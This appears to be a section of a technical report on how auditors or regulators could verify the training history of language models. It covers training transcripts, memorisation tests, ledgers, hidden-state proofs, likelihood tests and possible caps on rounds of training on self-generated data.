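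These tests would be easier to defeat if the prover could choose the starting weights and the order of the data. It could start close to the weights it wanted to reach, or design each batch to push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the starting weights and the data order from the dataset.

Training programs make random choices with a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. For a dataset with examples $d_1,\dots,d_a$ and a hash function $H$, the seed is

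$$s_{\text{seed}} = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_a)\circ s_{\text{rand}}\big),$$

where $\circ$ joins strings end to end. The prover chooses the 32-bit number $s_{\text{rand}}$, which allows several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns the seed into the initial weights and another turns it into the order of the examples. The last examples in that order become the held-out set.

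A prover might train on dataset $D^*$ but declare dataset $D$. Even if the two differ by only one character, $D$ gives a different seed, and therefore different initial weights and an unrelated order of training examples. The reported initial weights would not match the seed derived from $D$. The memorisation test would also fail, because most of the examples that $D$ assigns to a segment would not be those the model had just seen. Trying other versions of $D$ until one fits would take an infeasible number of attempts.

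The random order also makes it hard to design misleading examples, because the prover has to fix the data before learning what the model's weights will be when it trains on each example. Testing the order requires at least two checkpoints in each pass through the data. Otherwise, every example belongs to the same segment and the verifier can't tell one order from another.

### Results on GPT-2 and Pythia

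Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which divided the training run into 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In both families, memorisation of a segment's data was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment.

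The effect was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, when updates are small, it was faint in the smallest Pythia model but still clear in the largest. For the 1-billion-parameter model, sampling 0.1% of the data was enough to see it.

They then simulated several kinds of false transcript.

| What the prover did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Joined the records of two GPT-2 runs | The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier segments |
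| Made up checkpoints by averaging two real ones | The loss curve looked normal, but the usual memorisation pattern was missing in a 1% sample |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | A 1% sample separated these cases from honest training on GPT-2, over 20 random seeds |
| Added undeclared data to one segment, either 50% more web text or 5% more from GitHub | The memorisation test found nothing, but retraining the segment exposed it |

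The estimate of skipped data also worked on the two larger Pythia models, but it was too loose to be useful on the smallest.

Undeclared additions are the hardest to find, since the verifier can't test for memorisation of examples it doesn't have. Retraining reveals them, but only if the verifier picks a segment with added data. A large addition to one segment makes the weights move unusually far, so the verifier knows where to look. If the prover adds data to half of the 18 segments, retraining two at random catches it about 76% of the time. If the prover changes only one segment and the weights don't move noticeably further than usual, the chance is 11%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

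This limit matters for repeated rounds because filtered datasets can be very small. The 12-round RAFT run described earlier trained on fewer than 25,000 responses in total. At 200 tokens each, that is about 5 million tokens, or 1% of a GPT-2 segment. The smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested was about 3% of a segment, on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

### Data that arrives in stages

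Choi and colleagues say that the protocol does not apply to online learning or RL, "as the data is unknown in advance". But they also extend the seed construction to a prover who receives a sequence of datasets and trains on each before seeing the next. The prover derives a new seed from each dataset and continues training in the order that seed determines.

Both statements can be true because the construction requires hashing and shuffling a complete dataset before training on it begins. In fully on-policy RL, where the refresh interval is $s=1$, each round has only one batch, so there is no batch order to test. With $s=1{,}000$, each round has 1,000 batches to shuffle. The extension can therefore apply to repeated rounds even when the whole sequence acts like RL.

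Each dataset must also be large enough that the prover can't try different orders until one fits. This rules out only very small datasets. Even 100 examples can be divided equally between two segments in about $10^{29}$ ways, although a statistical test might accept some near matches.

The extension probably gives weaker protection than the original. In a pretraining run, the prover fixes the data without knowing what the weights will be when the model trains on it. In a loop, the prover already has the round's starting weights when it builds the dataset, and a short round may not change them much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's compliance, calls online learning incompatible with a randomised data order. It suggests that checks on how the data was generated might compensate. Choi and colleagues experimented only on pretraining,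 so they did not measure how well the extension works.

### A three-round loop that passes every check

Suppose a developer wants to improve checkpoint A at algebra. In each round, the latest checkpoint writes eight answers to each of 10,000 problems, and a filter saves the correct ones to a file. The developer publishes the file's digest, uses the digest to set the data order, and trains for one pass over the file, saving four checkpoints during the pass.

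| Round | Starting weights | Who wrote the answers | Answers kept out of 80,000 | Data order comes from | Final weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 20,000 | File 1 | B |
| 2 | B | B | 35,000 | File 2 | C |
| 3 | C | C | 45,000 | File 3 | D |

The verifier later receives the three files and all the checkpoints. It recomputes the digests and finds that they match. It derives the three data orders and confirms that round 2 began with exactly the weights that round 1 produced, and round 3 with those from round 2. It tests all 12 segments for fresh memorisation and retrains two of them. An honest developer should pass these checks, because checkpoint D resulted from training on files 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

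The protocol verifies which data the developer used, but the verifier still doesn't know who wrote the answers. The results would be the same if the developer said that schoolteachers had written all three files.

These tests make some lies harder. If the developer trained on answers written by checkpoint C but handed over a file of teachers' solutions, the model should show no new memorisation of that file. To hide the loop, a developer therefore has to hand over the real files and lie about where they came from. The verifier then has the true files and checkpoints, which any test of who wrote the answers would need.

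Restarting from the original model in each round would remove much of this evidence, because the final model's transcript would contain only checkpoint A and file 3.

### Training ledgers

A verifier who wants to count rounds also needs to know that the developer did not rewrite the record afterwards. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, describe a training ledger for this purpose, though their main interest is how to price data. Each entry records the step number, the documents in the batch, the test results and a commitment to the new weights. The program then computes

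$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1}\circ \text{entry}_t\big),$$

so each digest depends on all the earlier entries. Changing an entry for round 1 would change every digest after it. If the developer had already published the digest at the end of round 1, anyone could detect the change.

The ledger protects the record from later changes, but a developer could enter false batches from the start, so the verifier would still need to run retraining or memorisation tests. The entries also don't record which model wrote each document. The only experiments used a simple classifier and 12 training examples per subject, which is far too small to estimate a ledger's overhead for a language model.

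### Memorisation in larger models and after pretraining

Work since 2025 gives some reason to expect memorisation tests to scale. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether one model descends from another, using the fact that models remember later training examples better than earlier ones. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, they measured the correlation between how well the fine-tuned model predicted the base model's pretraining examples and the order of those examples in training. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would occur by chance at most about once in 100 million times.

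The models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, so traces of data order exist in models up to 12 times as large as any that Choi and colleagues tested, and these traces survive later fine-tuning. But this test combines weak evidence from many pretraining examples, whereas a verifier of repeated rounds would have to check much smaller datasets used after pretraining.

Filtered self-generated data could behave differently. A model already gives fairly high probability to answers it wrote itself, so training may lower the loss on them by less. Developers also often use low learning rates after pretraining, and Choi and colleagues found weaker memorisation at low rates. But several passes over a small file could strengthen the effect. An experiment on even one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning would help settle this.

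These tests should be easier to apply to rounds of fixed-dataset training than to on-policy RL, because the committed file contains all the target answers. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that an auditor of this kind of RL can't simply score the model on a fixed set of target answers, so it looks for changes in the model's behaviour on the prompts instead.

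### Repeating the training exactly

Another approach removes the small rounding differences, so that honestly repeating the training gives exactly the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) did this for fine-tuning GPT-2. Arun and colleagues built a software library that performs every calculation in a fixed order, which made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model about 60% slower.

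One scheme gives the same training job to at least two trainers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they diverged, narrows the dispute to one operation and repeats only that operation. The referee therefore needs little computing power, but the scheme works only if at least one trainer is honest. A regulator using it would need a second organisation to repeat every round of training with the developer's private data.

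In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made a full pretraining run exactly repeatable. Their model has 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 400 billion tokens over 80,957 updates. They published the data, a hash for every update and a checkpoint for every 100 updates, so anyone can repeat a single update on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. Training this way was about five times slower than with standard optimised software.

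Repeating an update exactly could expose the small additions that Choi and colleagues' tests miss, because even one undeclared example would normally change the hash. But auditors would have to repeat the altered update. If they check a random 1% of the updates, they have a 1% chance of catching a change to a single update.

Rounds after pretraining can be much shorter than pretraining itself. With 64 responses per batch, one pass through RAFT's 25,000 responses would take about 390 updates, so an auditor might be able to repeat them all. But Donaghy and colleagues audited only pretraining, and their results don't show how much compute it would take to repeat the updates for a much larger model.

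### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it had trained correctly without revealing the data or the weights, both of which transcripts expose to the verifier. However, Arun and colleagues estimate that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work of proving a training run by training only a small set of added weights. The developer commits to the dataset and the starting weights, then proves that each update used permitted examples and followed the declared procedure. Each proof links the weights before and after an update, and the system combines these proofs into one short proof for the run. A developer could produce one for every round of a training loop, just as it could supply an honest transcript.

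Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider proofs of full training impractical for large language models, and their method, *zkLLMPoT*, certifies test results instead. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the checkpoint's score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the model trained, because the proof contains nothing about its training. The proof could therefore show that a model is good at algebra, but not whether the developer trained it on one dataset or fifty.

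*ZKPROV* (2025) comes closer to establishing where the data came from. An authority, such as a hospital, approves a dataset, and the developer proves that a model's response is linked to that dataset without revealing the data. A regulator acting as the authority could limit approval to datasets written by people, but the proof would then be only as reliable as the regulator's knowledge of who wrote them.

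## Tests of whether a dataset came from the previous checkpoint

To count the rounds in a loop, an auditor has to determine which training files the developer's earlier checkpoints generated. Some developers will want to prove where their data came from, perhaps to show that they stayed within a limit, and decentralised RL projects already use tools that could help them. Catching a developer who falsely claims that schoolteachers wrote the data is harder. The most promising test for detecting such false claims compares the text's probability under two checkpoints, but nobody seems to have measured its error rate on successive rounds of training.

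### Comparing probabilities under two checkpoints

Suppose an auditor has checkpoints A and B from the three-round example in the previous section and wants to know which of them wrote a file of $n$ responses. The auditor runs every response through both models and computes

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi_B(y_i\mid x_i)-\log \pi_A(y_i\mid x_i)\big].$$

A positive total favours B over A. If B wrote the responses and nobody filtered them, each response adds, on average, the KL divergence of B from A. If that divergence is 0.5 nats, 100 responses give about 50 nats of evidence, so the file is about $e^{50}$, or $5\times10^{21}$, times as probable under B as under A. A divergence of 0.5 nats is plausible for one round, since an ideal round of best-of-4 moves a model 0.64 nats.

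If the terms are independent and roughly normally distributed, each has a variance of twice its mean, so the total for 100 responses is about 50 nats with a standard deviation of 10. If A had generated the file, the total would be about −50. An auditor who judged by the sign of the total would be wrong about once in 3.5 million files. With only ten responses, the error rate would be about 6%.

These theoretical error rates assume that the auditor computes the probabilities correctly. Developers often sample at a reduced "temperature", which makes likely tokens even likelier, and the auditor has to apply the same setting. Software can also introduce errors. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model with RL, using rollouts from volunteers' computers. The team found that the log-probabilities from its text-generation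 software were numerically unstable, so it recomputed them on the training machines.

A high total shows only that B is a better candidate than A. Even schoolteachers' solutions might be slightly more probable under B, because B is better at algebra. The auditor should therefore sample new responses from B and compare their average log-probability under B with that of the responses in the file. If B's own responses average −60 nats and those in the file average −200, B probably didn't write the file.

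The test also requires the checkpoint that generated the data. That checkpoint may be missing from the transcript if the developer restarted from the original model in each round.

### Correcting for the filter

Filtering changes the calculation because a better checkpoint gives higher probability to correct answers, whoever wrote them. Let $Z_A(x)$ and $Z_B(x)$ be the acceptance rates, the shares of each checkpoint's responses to prompt $x$ that pass the filter. Among responses that pass, the probability of a given response from B is $\pi_B(y\mid x)/Z_B(x)$. The corrected evidence from one response is therefore

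$$\log\frac{\pi_B(y\mid x)}{\pi_A(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{Z_B(x)}{Z_A(x)}.$$

In the three-round example, the filter kept 25% of A's answers and about 44% of B's. If these rates were the same for every prompt, the correction would be $\log(0.4375/0.25)\approx 0.56$ nats per response. Suppose the answers in a filtered file are on average 0.5 nats more probable under B than under A. Then 100 answers appear to give 50 nats of evidence for B, but after the correction they give about 6 nats of evidence for A.

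Acceptance rates vary by prompt, so the auditor needs both checkpoints' rates for each prompt. The auditor can estimate them by sampling from both models and running the developer's filter on the samples. If the filter keeps the best of several responses or removes duplicates, whether it keeps one response depends on the others. Per-prompt rates are then not enough, and the auditor has to simulate the whole selection.

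Filtering can remove all the evidence. In Ferbach and colleagues' idealised model with a right-or-wrong reward, training doesn't change the relative probabilities of the correct answers to a prompt. The corrected evidence is therefore exactly zero, and a file of correct answers from B looks the same as one from A. Real training also changes wording and solution methods, which should leave some evidence, but how much is an open question.

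The rejected answers would help identify which checkpoint produced the dataset. If the two candidate checkpoints have acceptance rates of 25% and 44%, the share of right answers alone gives about 0.08 nats of evidence per response, or about 83 nats from 1,000 unfiltered responses. This is a good reason to require developers to keep the raw samples.

### Proofs for a rollout

Decentralised RL projects pay strangers to generate rollouts with a particular checkpoint, and a stranger could save money by running a smaller or older model instead. To detect this, the projects use hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token before it chooses the next one. Different weights generally give different hidden states for the same text.

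Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed the method that Prime Intellect used. It works as follows:

1. While generating a response, the worker takes the final hidden state at every 32nd token and finds its 128 largest values.
2. The worker encodes their positions and sizes as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing the full hidden states for 32 tokens of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 262 kilobytes.
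3. The verifier runs the finished response through the stated checkpoint and finds the largest values again.
4. The verifier accepts the proof if the two sets of values are close enough.

The verifier can process all the tokens at once, whereas the worker had to produce them one by one. Jaghouar and colleagues report that checking is up to 100 times faster than generation, and making the proofs slowed their workers by only about 1%.

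The method must tolerate rounding differences between chips. A computer stores a number as a scale, called the exponent, and a set of digits. Ong and colleagues reject a proof if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent, and they also limit differences in the digits. The method classified every case they tested correctly. Honest proofs had at most 28 exponent mismatches across the chips and software tested, while proofs from a different model had at least 125 and those made with an altered prompt had at least 67.

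That perfect score comes from comparing separate models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Two successive checkpoints are far more alike, and Ong and colleagues warn that slight gradient updates are much harder to detect. A round of several hundred updates changes a model more than a single update does, but the effect of such a round on these error rates still needs to be measured.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the checkpoint wrote the text. A worker could generate a response with a smaller model, run it through the checkpoint and submit the hidden states. Jaghouar and colleagues added a check on the token probabilities. When a model samples its own text, most tokens have a high probability under that model. Text from a smaller model produces a second cluster of tokens with probabilities near zero. The verifier also rejects responses that stop early on an improbable end marker,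 and it recomputes which prompts each worker should have received, so workers can't pick easy ones.

An auditor could get stronger evidence by regenerating the response from the same random seed and checking that every token matches. Small rounding differences make this difficult, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to control them.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a similar proof in grail, another decentralised RL system. For each token, the grail Proof takes the 32 most prominent hidden-state values, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and compresses them into a four-byte "sketch". The verifier adjusts its tolerance to allow for differences between machines. The system is designed to reject rollouts from outdated as well as altered checkpoints, which is close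 to what an auditor of rounds needs. However, the experiments measure how much data the system has to send and how well the model learns, not how often the proof fails to distinguish neighbouring checkpoints.

A cooperative developer could attach such proofs to every line of a training file, and an auditor could then count the checkpoints that had contributed. The proofs can't expose undeclared model-written text, because a developer who wants to pass it off as human-written won't make proofs for it. A rule requiring proofs only for model-written data would still depend on the developer to say which data that was.

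### Sparse weight changes

Another possible sign of self-generated data is in the weights, and checking for it requires only the checkpoints before and after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, measured how many weights stayed the same, treating changes of up to $10^{-5}$ as no change.

| Training | Source of the data | Weights unchanged |
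|---|---|---|
| RL and preference training, ten released models | Mostly the model's own responses or similar text | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | Other text | 6% to 15% |
| DPO without earlier SFT on similar data | Other text | 7% to 8% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The model's own filtered responses | 91.2% |
| RAFT++, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The model's own filtered responses, regenerated many times | 69.4% |

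SFT on a model's own filtered responses therefore changes only a small share of the weights, as RL does. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that such sparse changes come mainly from training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. An auditor can't use sparsity to tell RL from repeated rounds of fixed-dataset training, but that matters little if the aim is to detect either. If a developer says that teachers wrote a dataset, but training on it left 91% of the weights unchanged, the auditor has a reason to ask more questions.

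A sparse weight change is little more than a reason to investigate further. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model kept 81.4% of its weights unchanged during DPO on a fixed preference dataset, so sparsity doesn't prove that there was a loop of generating data from each checkpoint and training on it. Nor can it be used to work out the number of rounds. In one RL run, the unchanged share fell early in training and then settled at around 80%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% unchanged after more than 8,000 updates.

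Miahi and Belilovsky offer a different explanation, based on rounding. Models usually run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which a change to a weight is lost unless it is larger than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.01, that is about $4\times10^{-5}$. At a typical RL learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, a weight of that size would need about 13 updates in the same direction before its BF16 value changed. In their runs, about 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients at each update, yet about 99% had the same BF16 value afterwards.

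If this is the main cause, ordinary SFT at a very low learning rate could produce a similar pattern. Mukherjee and colleagues used some released models whose training settings differed and were not always public, so differences in learning rate may explain some of the contrast in their table. Training two copies of one model with identical settings, one on the model's own responses and the other on responses written by people, would separate the two explanations.

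Miahi and Belilovsky also varied how often they regenerated the rollouts. Even when they did so only every 32 updates, more than 98.5% of the weights kept their BF16 values from one update to the next. Sparse weight changes are therefore not evidence of how often a developer refreshed its data.

### Ledgers and timestamps

Developers can count rounds most simply by recording which checkpoint generated each rollout. Some RL systems already keep such records because stale data can harm training. For example, the grail trainer stores rollouts with information about their staleness and gives priority to fresher ones when sampling.

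*Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller ledger, intended to help decide which updates to trust when the answer checker used in RL makes mistakes. For each update, the ledger lists the checkpoint that generated the rollouts, the age of the rollouts in updates, the number of newly generated tokens, the number of calls to the checker, the KL divergence, and the ratio between the current and original probabilities of the text.

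The number of rounds can be calculated from a ledger of generated tokens. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-0.8B was trained for 64 updates on GSM8K, and 128,000 tokens were generated each time the data was refreshed. Dividing the total number of new tokens by 128,000 gives the number of datasets.

| Refresh schedule | New tokens | Datasets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.128 million | 1 | 74.1% |
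| Every 8 updates | 1.024 million | 8 | 74.9% |
| Every update | 8.192 million | 64 | 75.3% |

Using 64 datasets instead of one improved accuracy by only 1.2 points, and eight datasets gave most of that gain. With 1,319 test questions and three training runs per method, differences this small could be noise. The model is also very small by current standards, so the result adds only a little to the evidence that few rounds can be enough.

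A developer could write false entries in a ledger, but an auditor can check some of them. If the ledger lists checkpoint B as the source of a response, the auditor can use a TOPLOC proof to test whether B processed it. The auditor can also recompute the probability ratios from the two checkpoints and compare them with the recorded values.

Timestamps give weaker evidence. In a loop, the developer creates checkpoint B, then a dataset, then checkpoint C. Digests published in that order are consistent with B having generated the dataset, but a developer using human data could publish in the same order. Publishing the dataset's digest before B's doesn't rule out a loop either, because a digest shows only that a file existed by a certain time. The developer could have trained B and used it to generate the dataset before publishing either digest.

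Even honest records can be wrong. In a small pilot run by Hu and colleagues, the times in the result files conflicted with those from the scheduler, the program that starts and collects computing jobs, so they declined to infer how long the run had taken. An auditor would want timestamps from an outside party as well as the developer's own logs.

### Computing spent on generation

Training on human data requires no rollouts, so unexplained rollout generation before a training run suggests a loop of generation and training. In *INTELLECT-2*, generating rollouts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, partly because the system discarded prompts for which every response earned the same reward and kept sampling until it had a full batch.

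Generation can take an even larger share of the arithmetic in filtered SFT. Running a token through a model takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If a developer samples 32 responses to each prompt, keeps one and trains on it once, generation takes about 11 times as much arithmetic as training. Keeping more of the responses, or training on them several times, lowers the ratio.

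The total computation for generating responses can still be small. A 12-round RAFT run with 2,048 prompts per round and 32 responses to each would generate about 786,000 responses. If each response is 200 tokens long, generating them all with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about $2\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, which a single modern AI chip could probably do in a few hours. Long software tasks on a much larger model would require far more computation.

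Total computing use is weak evidence by itself that a company generated a dataset from its previous checkpoint, because a company with millions of customers also generates a lot of text for them. Job records that link a particular checkpoint to a batch of training prompts would be much stronger evidence, since customers don't usually send thousands of GSM8K questions 32 times each.

### When the developer hides the loop

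A developer who has to pass the transcript checks will probably hand over the real files and lie only about their source. The likelihood test and the measurement of weight changes can then work without the developer's help if the auditor has the relevant checkpoints. The auditor can't rely on proofs and ledgers here, because the developer decides what goes into them.

Rewriting the responses, mixing them with other text or using another model weakens both remaining signals. If the data comes from another developer's RL-trained model, the audited developer has no earlier checkpoint that produced it. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is independent of RL. But a strong match with the previous checkpoint is hard to explain innocently once the auditor has corrected for the filter.

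An auditor has to look beyond the training files to find generation that a developer hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into checking that declared uses of computing power are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared ones. For known data centres, it suggests comparing the declared work with measurements such as electricity use. Inspectors would also need to look for hidden data centres. The paper lists several unsolved problems in these methods, including how to estimate the electricity a given job should use.

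It also deals with thousands of chips running for months. A gap of a few chip-hours, enough for the small RAFT run above, would be too small to distinguish from measurement error. For loops of that size, people may be a better source of evidence. The same report proposes whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need no new technology but whose success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Somebody has to write the filter, start the generation jobs and load the results into the next training run, and that engineer would know where the data came from.

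## What a cap on rounds would and would not limit

Even an inspector who could trace every training file to the model that wrote it would need a rule to enforce. A cap on rounds is the obvious candidate, but it is hard to define, and a developer could still select data more strictly within each round. The cap also would not limit the use of data written by another company's RL-trained model unless it covered outside data.

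### What a rule could count

Suppose a developer starts from checkpoint A, which was trained only on human-written text. In each of three rounds, the latest checkpoint generates 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and a reward model selects the best response to each prompt. The developer trains once on these 10,000 responses in batches of 50, so each round takes 200 updates. The final checkpoint is D. A rule could measure this run in at least five ways.

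| Unit | Value for this run | How a developer could get around a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds within a run | 3 | Declare each round a separate run |
| Generations of model-written data in D's ancestry | 3 | Say that people wrote the data |
| Refresh interval | 200 updates | Use smaller batches, which give more updates on the same data |
| Samples per kept response | 16 | Use more rounds with fewer samples |
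| Total selection | About 7.3 nats from A, in the ideal case | Measure from the latest release instead of from A |

Text written by people is generation 0. A model's generation is the highest found in its training data, and anything it writes is one generation higher. The first file in the example is therefore generation 1, the third is generation 3, and so is D. Restarting from A in every round doesn't lower the count, because the last file's generation stays the same.

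Applied strictly, this count would put almost every developer past generation 0. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the base model for its reasoning model R1 only on web pages and e-books. The company added no synthetic data on purpose, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model was past generation 0 before anyone fine-tuned it. A workable rule would have to ignore stray model-written text and count only data that someone generated or selected for training.

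A minimum refresh interval would restrict ordinary RL. In R1's first RL stage, the model wrote 8,192 responses at a time, which the training program split into 16 batches, so $s$ was 16. A minimum of 1,000 updates would rule that out, but the developer in the example could meet it without changing the files by training on 10 responses at a time instead of 50. A minimum number of responses per dataset would be harder to evade.

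The number of samples per kept response measures how selective the filter was, but it also depends on how good the model is. In the algebra loop that passed every transcript check, the filter never changed, yet the developer needed 4 samples per kept response in the first round, 2.3 in the second and 1.8 in the third. An auditor also can't check this number without the rejected responses.

Measuring in nats comes closest to capturing how much the loop changed the model. An auditor can sample responses from D and average the difference between their log-probabilities under D and under A, without knowing where any file came from. But this figure includes every change in the model's behaviour, even those from fine-tuning on a human-written textbook, and long responses add more nats than short ones. A limit in nats would therefore restrict training that the rule is meant to allow, so it makes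 more sense as a trigger for closer inspection.

### Selection strength under a fixed number of rounds

The values of $n$ in repeated best-of-$n$ rounds multiply, so a developer can use fewer rounds by drawing more samples in each. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, every row of this table produces the same final model.

| Rounds | Samples per prompt in each round | Total samples per prompt |
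|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 24 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 2 | 64 | 128 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Lowering the cap from three rounds to two would make generation take 2.7 times as much compute. Lowering it to one would make it take 85 times as much, which may still be feasible. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 10,000 prompts and answers of 200 tokens, the one-round version takes about $1.1\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips perform $10^{22}$ operations in about a week of training. At that pace the job would take about two hours. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so a day might be more realistic.

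A real model would not learn everything from one very strict selection, and picking the best of 4,096 responses is more likely to select one that the reward model has overrated than picking from a smaller set. A cap on rounds would therefore have some effect even on short tasks, though nobody has measured how much.

Capping both rounds and samples per kept response would set a firmer limit than capping rounds alone. With three rounds and 16 samples per kept response, selection can make any one response at most $16^3 = 4{,}096$ times as likely as it was at the start. Several passes over the same dataset can push a model further than the selected data alone would, so the rule would need to limit passes as well.

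### The case for a cap

A cap on rounds is most restrictive for tasks with many steps. In the ten-door example, the agent learned to open about one door per round, so a cap of three rounds would stop it after about three doors. To open all ten, it would have to get through at least four new doors by luck in one of the rounds. With 100 codes per door, that happens about once in 100 million attempts, so taking more samples is no longer a practical substitute for more rounds.

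A developer can get around the cap if the simulation can start in front of any door. The agent can then practise on all ten doors at once and learn to open them in a single round. Whether a cap limits a real agent therefore depends partly on whether the developer can break the task into pieces.

A cap would also slow the feedback between a model and its training data, and the regulator could slow it further by lengthening the pause between rounds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions requiring public datasets to be old enough that hiding something in them would be impractically slow, though this would somewhat reduce performance. The regulator could extend this idea to every dataset. If a developer had to publish a file's digest six months before training on it, three rounds would take at least a year and a half, however many samples the developer drew.

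The records that a cap would require might be more useful than the limit itself. A developer limited to three rounds would have to declare each one, along with its filter and the checkpoint that generated the data. The developer would then have to explain a fourth batch of filtered responses, which would be routine without a cap.

### One dataset from an RL-trained model

The largest loophole in any cap on rounds is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on text written by a stronger one (the teacher). The student can gain much of the capability the teacher gained from RL without generating any training data of its own.

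DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale RL, then used about 800,000 examples curated with R1 to fine-tune smaller open models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the smaller models included Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. None of the smaller models went through RL. DeepSeek also ran RL directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives percent accuracy on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports the averages.

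| Training of the Qwen 32B base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | 58.45 |
| SFT on R1's data | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 71.55 |

A model trained on one fixed dataset scored 13 points higher than one trained with thousands of steps of RL. A cap that counted only rounds of training on data the model wrote itself would not limit the better model, because it had no such rounds.

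DeepSeek used the same route while building R1 itself. After one stage of RL, the team filtered the resulting model's responses, added other data, and trained the original base model on the combined file. Guo and colleagues report that the RL-trained model scored 74.0% on AIME 2024 and the retrained base model scored 78.1%. The scores were 95.9% and 95.4% on MATH-500, and 63.5% and 64.6% on LiveCodeBench. The added data may explain some of the retrained model's performance, but training on a single file seems to have given a model that had never been through RL nearly all of what RL had achieved on these tests.

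Other comparisons show a smaller advantage for distillation, or none. *Scale or Reason?* reports that the French company Mistral found that a 24-billion-parameter model distilled from a larger one averaged 60.71, against 58.91 for the same model trained only with RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on three mathematics tests. A version trained with DAPO, a stronger RL recipe, averaged 93.6%, against 91.4% for one distilled from R1. Good RL can therefore beat distillation, but a gap of about two points is too small to reassure a regulator who wants to keep the effects of RL out of a model.

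Distillation may even give a student abilities that RL on the student would not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured how many problems different versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve given many attempts at each. The version distilled from R1 consistently solved more problems than the base model, while RL did not extend the range of problems the base model could solve.

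*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) points out that a fixed file from a teacher doesn't cover every situation the student reaches. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on-policy distillation gave better results than RL from the same 8-billion-parameter student, with about a tenth of RL's 17,920 GPU-hours. A ban on reward-based training would not apply to this method, which uses no reward, but a minimum refresh interval would, because the method needs fresh responses from the student.

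Enforcing a rule that allowed zero rounds would therefore require knowing who wrote any outside data and how that writer had been trained. The generation count covers this in principle. R1's second RL stage had 1,700 steps, which at 16 steps per dataset comes to about 106 datasets, so anything R1 writes would exceed a small cap. But the buyer of a dataset may not know its history. An auditor can at least run the likelihood test against the teacher's weights if they are public, but otherwise needs the teacher's owner to cooperate.

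Some model owners already make distillation harder for outsiders. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) notes that many leading models don't reveal their full reasoning, which leaves less for a student model to learn from. Hiding the reasoning does not stop a company from distilling its own models.

### The cost to ordinary developers

A zero-round rule would stop work like the quantum field theory project. To train small models to reason about theoretical physics, its researchers sampled data from a stronger teacher model and passed it through a verification pipeline. They then tried SFT on the teacher's solutions and RL on problems the teacher had written. Anyone writing such a rule would have to decide whether model-written problems count as well as model-written answers. The researchers regard both approaches as forms of distillation, because the teacher's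 knowledge of physics limits what the student can learn from either.

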